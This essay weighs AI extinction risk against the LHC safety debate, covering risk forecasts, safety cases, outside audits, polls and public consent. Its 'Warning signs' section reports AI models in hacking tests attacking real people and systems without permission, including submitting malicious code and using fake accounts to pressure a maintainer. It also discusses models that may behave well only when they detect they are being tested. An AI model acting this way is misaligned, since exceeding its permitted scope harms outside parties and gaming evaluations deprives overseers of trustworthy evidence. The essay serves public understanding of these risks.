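A superintelligence would not have to break any law of nature to kill people, but no established theory predicts that it would kill them. Engineers train a model on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals line by line, and then test how it behaves. They have no equation to predict whether a model much cleverer than its makers would still obey them.

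Some skeptics complain that nobody has explained how AI would cause human extinction. A professor of AI made this point in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, about the one-sentence statement of May 2023. The organisers' website listed eight kinds of risk, but the professor could see how only one, the use of AI in weapons, might lead to extinction. The professor thought those making the claim had a duty to explain the rest.

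A common reply is that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them. This explains why the AI extinction story has gaps, but it also makes the fear hard to test. Giddings and Mangano could test the black hole scenario because each step had numbers in it.

Richards and colleagues think AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction, but they describe what it would take. An AI could do without people only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories, including the logistics between them. Otherwise, it would need to control weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people into acting for it. These are possible routes in outline, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely the steps are.

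### Are the probabilities any use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a skeptic: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. Asteroids show how the first two can work. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. AI extinction has no similar past cases or theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the brain's, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

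The remaining evidence is people's judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with a strong record of forecasting tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

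A good track record does not help much either, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better. A forecaster who puts a one-in-a-million danger at 1% can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such estimates, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

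They are right about the numbers but less convincing about policy. They write that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but one reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident about what raises it. The thought experiment has a similar problem. A forecaster who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance cannot prove it from a track record, and nobody would survive to record the error if the forecast were wrong.

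Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. Germany's Constitutional Court placed it on scientists when it considered the LHC, holding that they must be able to rule out an apocalyptic disaster for all practical purposes before the state takes part. Better forecasting can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who has to prove their case when neither side can calculate the risk.

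### Warning signs

No collider has ever produced a small version of the feared disaster. Physicists have searched detector data for black holes and strangelets and found neither. AI developers and testers, however, have already seen models deceive people and act without permission.

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a hacking exercise in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. To find out the worst they could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*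 (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, did so in nine of its 43 runs.

AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour.

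Perhaps the model thought the people were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by recreating the test in simulation and studying the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

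Newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would be very hard to catch by testing, a problem that particle detectors don't have.

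In the second case, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems on four occasions during hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had a better excuse than Mythos 5, because they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when in fact an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly and left them connected.

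How Anthropic found these cases is more worrying. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records and turned up three. Anthropic came across the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while collecting records to share with an outside reviewer. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Other tests have had mixed results. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of the same general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested four leading models in the spring, found no confirmed case of them sabotaging AI safety research.

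Neither of the two hacking cases shows a model trying to harm humanity, or able to. The models were doing a task that people had given them, and they went beyond its limits. Such incidents would be expected if AI were on the way to escaping human control, but also if it were an unreliable new technology that engineers will gradually fix, so they do little to settle which description is correct. They do show that a model trained to respect limits cannot be relied on to respect them.

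### One start date or many small steps

The LHC was one machine with one owner and a scheduled date for its first beam, so a government that wanted to prevent the risk knew what to stop and when. Advanced AI has many developers in several countries, and there is no single day on which the danger begins.

AI companies have the advantage that they already release models one after another and can withdraw a bad one. Plaga had to ask CERN to raise the collider's energy in small steps and look for trouble after each one. Richards and colleagues think there would be plenty of chances to intervene, because automating the whole economy would take a long time and people would see it happening. AISI's test is an example of such intervention, since the institute stopped it, investigated and improved its security.

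But AISI controlled the computers. A company cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it, and it may not want to stop for a warning if its competitors carry on. A checkpoint also works only if somebody recognises it and has time to act.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that it is unclear what a probability of AI extinction assumes about people's efforts to prevent it. The chance that an asteroid is heading for the Earth does not depend on human behaviour. But companies work on making AI controllable even without fears of extinction, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline for measuring the danger. The collider was like the asteroid, because the laws of nature had already determined whether its collisions could destroy the Earth, whereas a warning about AI can turn out to be false because people acted on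 it.

### The price of waiting

A delay to the LHC in 2008 would have cost money, disrupted careers and postponed the discovery of the Higgs boson, but nobody's life depended on the collider starting on time. Advanced AI might speed up medical progress and reduce poverty, so delaying it could lead to deaths that it would have prevented.

Häggström compares the choice to that of a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge begins to lift. The taxi could jump the gap and save five minutes, but with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

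Five minutes is a very short delay, though, and AI could be delayed for much longer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, far too generously, that a superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived. Even then, waiting a year would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the benefits were more realistic, a smaller reduction would be enough. This calculation counts only people now alive, and it leaves open whether waiting would reduce the risk at all. If nobody learned how to control AI during that year, the delay would lose lives without making anyone safer.

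CERN maintained that the LHC posed no danger, so it never argued that the benefits justified a risk. Some heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, have admitted that AI does pose a danger.

### Putting AI into the formula

Ord and colleagues' formula calculates the probability of a catastrophe by adding two probabilities. The first is that the safety argument is sound but the catastrophe happens anyway, and the second is that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. For the LHC, the first probability was tiny, and the dispute was about the second. No widely accepted safety argument for AI makes even the first probability tiny.

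The nearest attempts concern particular models. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, describes one. Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. This modest claim covers two models that newer ones have since replaced, and we can infer little from it about a superintelligence.

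A flawed argument is a real possibility here. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. The conclusion could still have been right, as the conclusion of the RHIC reviews was despite the mistakes Kent found in them.

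The table below applies the formula to invented cases. It uses 5% as the risk that remains when an argument about AI fails. This matches the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, though that answer also covered outcomes short of extinction.

| Argument | Risk if it is sound | Chance it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider is safe (Ord and colleagues' example) | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
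| AI is safe | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 5% | About 0.5% |
| AI is deadly | 99% | 1 in 2 | 5% | About 52% |
| No argument about AI | – | – | 5% | 5% |

If the risk from AI is 5% when a safety argument is wrong, the argument would need less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong to bring the overall risk down to one in a million. Ord and colleagues would have expected even a single simple calculation to be wrong more often than that.

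The same reasoning works against extreme pessimism. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Someone who would estimate 5% if the argument for doom failed can reach 99.99% only if they think the chance of a flaw in that argument is below about 1 in 9,500. The possibility of a mistake therefore pulls both very low and very high estimates towards what a person would have believed without the argument.

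Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom making a similar point, that doubts about a risk assessment often matter more than the assessment itself. They agree, but add that this reasoning always ends in a guess, because no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong. Critics of CERN also had to guess how dangerous the LHC would be if its reviewers were mistaken. That guess stayed small because a disaster would still have required a long chain of unlikely physics, whereas the guess about AI has no similar constraint.

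Max Tegmark wants AI companies to put a number on the risk anyway, as the atomic bomb's physicists supposedly did. In May 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported that he had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. PC Gamer quoted him as saying that it was not enough for a company to "feel good about" its system. He hoped that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for all of them to comply.

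The physicists who worked on the atomic bomb could use measurements of how nuclei react. AI companies have nothing comparable for loss of control, so their estimates, like Tegmark's 90%, would be open to all of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections. The useful part of Tegmark's proposal is the shared method. A number published alone would be no more informative than a survey answer, but if companies also published their reasoning, outsiders could look for the weakest step, as Kent did with the RHIC bounds.

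### Who has checked, and what they could see

Most of the LSAG worked at CERN, which was a fair reason for suspicion. But CERN published its safety case for the LHC, so anyone with the right training could check every step, as Plaga did within weeks and Sokolov and Pshirkov did eight years later.

No AI company has published a similar argument that superintelligence would be safe. Companies write risk reports about models they have already built. AISI uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and in 2024 it announced plans to sketch such arguments for models more advanced than any that existed. It also published a template for one common type, which argues that a model is safe because it is unable to cause a particular harm. Even a sound argument of this type may not apply to the next model, so it matters how fast models are improving.

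METR spent the autumn of 2026 trying to measure this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measure, a combined score on many tests, gave a figure of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when models from other developers were included. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. This is relevant to extinction because many versions of the fear begin with AI learning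 to improve AI, though it does not show that the later steps would follow.

The public cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the removed material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration. He thought Anthropic deserved credit for allowing the investigation at all, and wanted Congress to demand the full version.

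CERN could publish everything because nobody could use a paper on white dwarfs to build a more dangerous collider. Anthropic has a serious reason not to, since publishing its research methods might bring about the race that people are worried about. But the secrecy also protects its business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given deletion serves.

In the public version of an earlier report, Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read. The company's central estimate in the private version was just below a doubling. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement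 was defensible, but it did not tell readers how close the estimate was to two.

It mattered because Anthropic uses such measurements, under its safety policy, to decide when to take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as writing that, based on METR's assessment of the speed-up and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

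METR is more independent of Anthropic than most of the LSAG was of CERN, but readers have to take much of METR's argument on trust, while they could check the LSAG's themselves. CERN's reviewers were also judging whether a finished machine was safe to run, whereas METR was measuring how quickly one company was progressing and had not been asked to decide whether the company should continue.

More reviews are planned. In September 2026 Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It also stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.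 Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

How much those auditors can tell the public will depend on the terms they accept, which have already changed once at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let the company veto the whole review, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove only information that was not already public, and it did so extensively.

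## Whether the public should have to consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that they included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

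In its press release, the Future of Life Institute complained that companies were pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The Statement does not specify what would count as consent. It could be a referendum, a vote in parliament or a run of favourable opinion polls, and these might well produce different results. This vagueness probably made it easier for both Bannon and Prince Harry to sign it.

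Some people who fear a disaster still oppose a ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

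### How the LHC would have fared

The LHC had scientific consensus when it started, since nearly all the physicists who knew the relevant theory accepted CERN's safety case. Nobody knows whether it had public buy-in. The governments of CERN's member states had approved it in the 1990s, but no country asked its voters. The poll Ellis mentioned in his talk at CERN is only weak evidence that voters would have rejected the LHC, because the poll's origin is unknown.

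AI researchers have not yet reached a scientific consensus on superintelligence, and they disagree widely about the danger. Even people who work on safety full time do not claim to have a solution. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

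The LHC also suggests an objection to requiring public consent. If CERN had needed to win a referendum in the summer of 2008, a majority might have refused. Newspapers were reporting that the machine might end the world, and the best rebuttal relied on arguments about white dwarfs and extra dimensions that few voters could check. CERN would then have left a nearly finished machine idle, and not discovered the Higgs boson with it, to avoid a disaster that physicists had good reasons to think impossible. A consent rule lets the public block a project whether or not its fears are justified, which gives the project's opponents a reason to spread fear.

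The collider is weak evidence for this objection because no vote took place. At most, its history shows that the experts were right, and we can only guess whether voters would have believed them. Swiss farming is a better example. In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. A national research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment, but parliament has extended the ban several times. So voters can block something that scientists consider safe, and the ban can continue after research finds no harm. The Swiss ban did exempt research, though, which allowed the programme to go ahead.

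### The Geneva referendum of 1953

People in the canton of Geneva once voted on a proposal to prohibit CERN there. Opponents forced the vote after the council planning the laboratory chose Geneva as its site in 1952.

According to the Commune de Meyrin, the municipality where CERN was built, opponents in the campaign worried above all about Swiss neutrality. Some people also expected dangerous emanations from the laboratory, and some thought it would make Geneva a target for bombing in a war. Supporters replied that the research was neither military nor dangerous, and that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city. They also promised economic benefits.

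Educated people were among the opponents. Genève internationale's *The boson finds a home* quotes William Rappard, a Swiss diplomat who had helped bring the League of Nations to Geneva. He asked whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory if it had contained a laboratory like this one. Swiss communists objected because the Soviet Union was not taking part.

On 28 and 29 June 1953, about 69% of voters rejected the ban, by 16,539 votes to 7,332, according to CERN's *Where to build?* and Meyrin's account. Genève internationale gives 16,528 votes against the ban. Only men voted, because women in Geneva could not vote until 1960. Two days later, nine countries signed the convention that set up CERN.

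Eight years after Hiroshima, a majority voted to accept a nuclear laboratory nearby, which is a counterexample to the claim that frightened voters will always stop science. The vote also came before anyone had built anything, so a refusal would have wasted far less than one in 2008.

However, the people of Geneva were weighing a local danger against local benefits. The LHC's opponents feared for the whole world, most of which had little to gain from a collider near Geneva.

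### The debate over the next collider

CERN's neighbours recently had another chance to give their opinion, this time on the Future Circular Collider. It would occupy a new 91-kilometre tunnel and initially cost about 15 billion Swiss francs.

The French national commission for public debate (CNDP) opened a formal debate on the project with its *Décision n° 2026 / 44 / CERN FCC / 4* (2026). AlphaGalileo's *The public consultation process for the Future Circular Collider* gives the dates as 2 June to 1 October 2026 in France and 18 May to 2 October in Switzerland, where organisers planned workshops and site visits for anyone living in the country. People can ask questions and object in both processes, but they do not vote on the project. The decision on whether to build it will come in 2028 at the earliest.

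As part of the French debate, CNDP (2026) ran a citizens' survey that drew more than 100 reasoned replies. It sorted them by theme but did not count how many people held each view, so CERN can learn from the survey what people worry about but not whether most of them would approve.

Critics have raised concerns common to large building projects. The Swiss environmental group noe21 pointed to 8.2 million cubic metres of excavated rock, which would cost 400 to 800 million francs to dispose of. It also asked why the project's documents did not mention that many residents were worried about the collider or rejected it outright.

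The first machine in the tunnel would collide electrons with positrons. The 100 TeV proton collider that Sokolov and Pshirkov studied, for which the evidence from white dwarfs has a gap, would follow decades later and reach much higher energies. Approving the tunnel now would not mean approving the proton collider, but much of the money will be spent by the time CERN publishes a safety case for it. Something similar happened with the LHC. Asking the public for consent at each stage would avoid this.

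### Who has a claim to be asked

CERN could argue that the public had consented to the LHC through its elected governments, which paid for the machine and voted on it in the CERN Council. Citizens who disliked the result could vote those governments out. By contrast, private companies are trying to build superintelligence, mostly with investors' money, and no parliament decided that they should. The public can influence them only through laws or as customers.

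The difference matters but isn't absolute. Americans who feared the LHC were not represented even in this indirect way. The next collider may also rely partly on private money. Donors have pledged 860 million euros, which noe21 describes as a first in CERN's history. And elected governments can still regulate AI companies.

People exposed to something may have a claim to be asked first, even if the experts are right that it is safe. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that every doctor recommends, and the patient can refuse even for a bad reason. On this view, CERN should have asked for the public's consent before starting the collider in 2008.

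But patients decide only for themselves. If everyone on Earth had the same right to refuse a collider, one person could stop it. A majority vote would avoid this, but it would expose the minority to a risk they never accepted. Deciding who should vote is also hard. The Swiss and the French live closest to the LHC, but a black hole that consumed the Earth would have killed people in Peru too. No institution can hold a referendum of the whole world.

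People also expose one another to small risks without asking, as drivers do with pedestrians. A right to be asked must therefore begin at some level of risk, and somebody has to judge whether a project reaches it. For the LHC, that judgment depends on whether CERN's reviewers or their critics were right about the risk. The case for asking the public is much stronger for AI, because some of the people building it think there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and the exemption for small everyday risks does not cover a risk that large.

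A lawmaker worried about unfounded fear could require scientific consensus but not a public vote. The LHC would have passed that test, and superintelligence would currently fail it. Many Americans might be content with this. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll on who should determine the path of advanced AI, in which international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second.

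Such a rule would need a way to choose the scientists, and no profession is as obvious a choice for superintelligence as particle physicists were for the LHC.

Scientists also have no special authority over whether a safe technology is worth having. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the institute, 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race, and 74% were concerned that it could concentrate power in technology companies. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its owners would address the concern about extinction but might concentrate power further, and people could reject it for that reason without making a scientific mistake.

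### What the polls asked

Polls are the closest thing so far to a public vote on superintelligence. The newest one to cover it by name came from the communications firm Bryson Gillette and is reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The poll defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers AI in general. The table compares these two polls with the Future of Life Institute's poll and an older one from the research group Rethink Priorities.

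| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Future of Life Institute, September to October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
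| Same poll | Same | When to develop expert-level AI | 40% not until proven safe and controllable, 17% never |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | A pause on AI research | 51% in favour, 25% opposed |

The two 64% results mean different things. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast may only want it to go more slowly. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on a poll whose headline finding was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This does not contradict Bryson Gillette's result, since somebody can want better AI tools without wanting a machine that is smarter than everyone.

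The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven safe with people who would never accept it. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interpreted the figure as agreement with the Statement. But the "never" group wants something stricter than the Statement, and neither answer mentions public buy-in.

The separate figures for expert-level AI are more informative. More than twice as many people wanted to wait for proof of safety as wanted a permanent ban. If opinions on superhuman AI divide similarly, a scientific consensus might win over many of those who now object, and requiring public buy-in would add less of an obstacle than it seems.

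Only 5% wanted either kind of AI developed as quickly as possible. In the press release, Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, turned this into a claim about "95% of Americans". That 95% includes everyone who would be happy with slow, regulated progress, so it is weak evidence of support for a ban. The institute also organised the Statement and published the poll three days before it, which is another reason to look closely at the questions.

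Rethink Priorities measured the effect of wording more directly by asking about a pause in somewhat more neutral terms than YouGov had. It found 51% support, compared with YouGov's 58–61%. A difference of seven to ten points would not have changed which side had more support, but it could decide a close referendum.

Answers may also depend on how the question is worded. Bryson Gillette asked about *companies* building superintelligence, and some of those who objected might have accepted a public project like CERN. Its definition of superintelligence mentioned strategy and persuasion, which sound more threatening than curing diseases. Voters would probably also have answered differently about the LHC if a pollster had called it "a machine that might create a black hole" rather than "an experiment that safety reviewers have approved".

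Still, the polls all show that most Americans are uneasy about AI. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. If buy-in means majority support for building superintelligence now, American polls show no sign of it, though they don't measure opinion in other countries.

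### Between a public veto and no say at all

An independent review with a risk limit published in advance, as Kent wanted for colliders, would let the public hold scientists to a standard without a vote. This would suit a collider better than AI, because nobody can calculate the chance that a superintelligence escapes control. For AI, a regulator could instead limit things it can measure, such as how often a model takes unauthorised action in tests, and require developers to stop when a model exceeds those limits. But a model might behave well only because it detected the test.

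A citizens' assembly would involve the public directly. Organisers choose a group of residents at random, usually about a hundred, who question experts from several sides before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and voters then approved the change it had recommended. An assembly on the LHC could have heard from both Ellis and Plaga over several weekends, which would have given its members a better basis for a decision than a newspaper headline. But they would have been about as unable to check the calculations as Johnson's imaginary judge, and whoever chose the experts would have had a lot of influence.

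Random selection also makes an assembly more representative than the French survey on the next collider, which included only people who chose to reply. But a hundred people cannot consent on behalf of everyone else, so an assembly works best when it advises a parliament or voters.

Legislation is the most familiar way to obtain consent, because voters can replace the people who pass it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for an American law on frontier models, the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

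1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
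4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to develop the next.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

The power to block training would go much further than any power the American courts had over the LHC. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for using it, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That process would still need a definition of unacceptable risk, and a regulator who shared Kent's views could define it very differently from one who shared Scott Aaronson's.

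Under the Statement, nobody may build superintelligence until supporters of building it have convinced both scientists and the public, whereas Amodei's plan lets companies continue unless the government finds a reason to stop them. When nobody can calculate the risk, whether development is allowed or banned by default may matter more than the quality of the review.

The waiting period might not achieve much by itself. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two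 that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk. The forecast depends on many assumptions and leaves out his fifth principle, which might slow AI development more.

In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could mostly exceed. Voters in a worried state could then demand stricter rules, although a disaster could still start in a state with weaker ones.

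Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. If he is right, a majority of voters could want a law, elect a Congress that passes it, and still not get it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international principles for AI on the same day as Amodei's essay. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to turn these principles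 into a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies.

Burnham said that AI's future must be "shaped by elected governments serving the public". Governments approved the LHC in a similar way, deciding on their citizens' behalf, but Burnham also wants the public to hear about AI's risks as developers discover them. The principles do not cover what should happen if people then object. Many countries also have no seat at the G20, and their citizens would be in much the same position as the Americans who feared the LHC in 2008, exposed to a risk that other people's governments had accepted.
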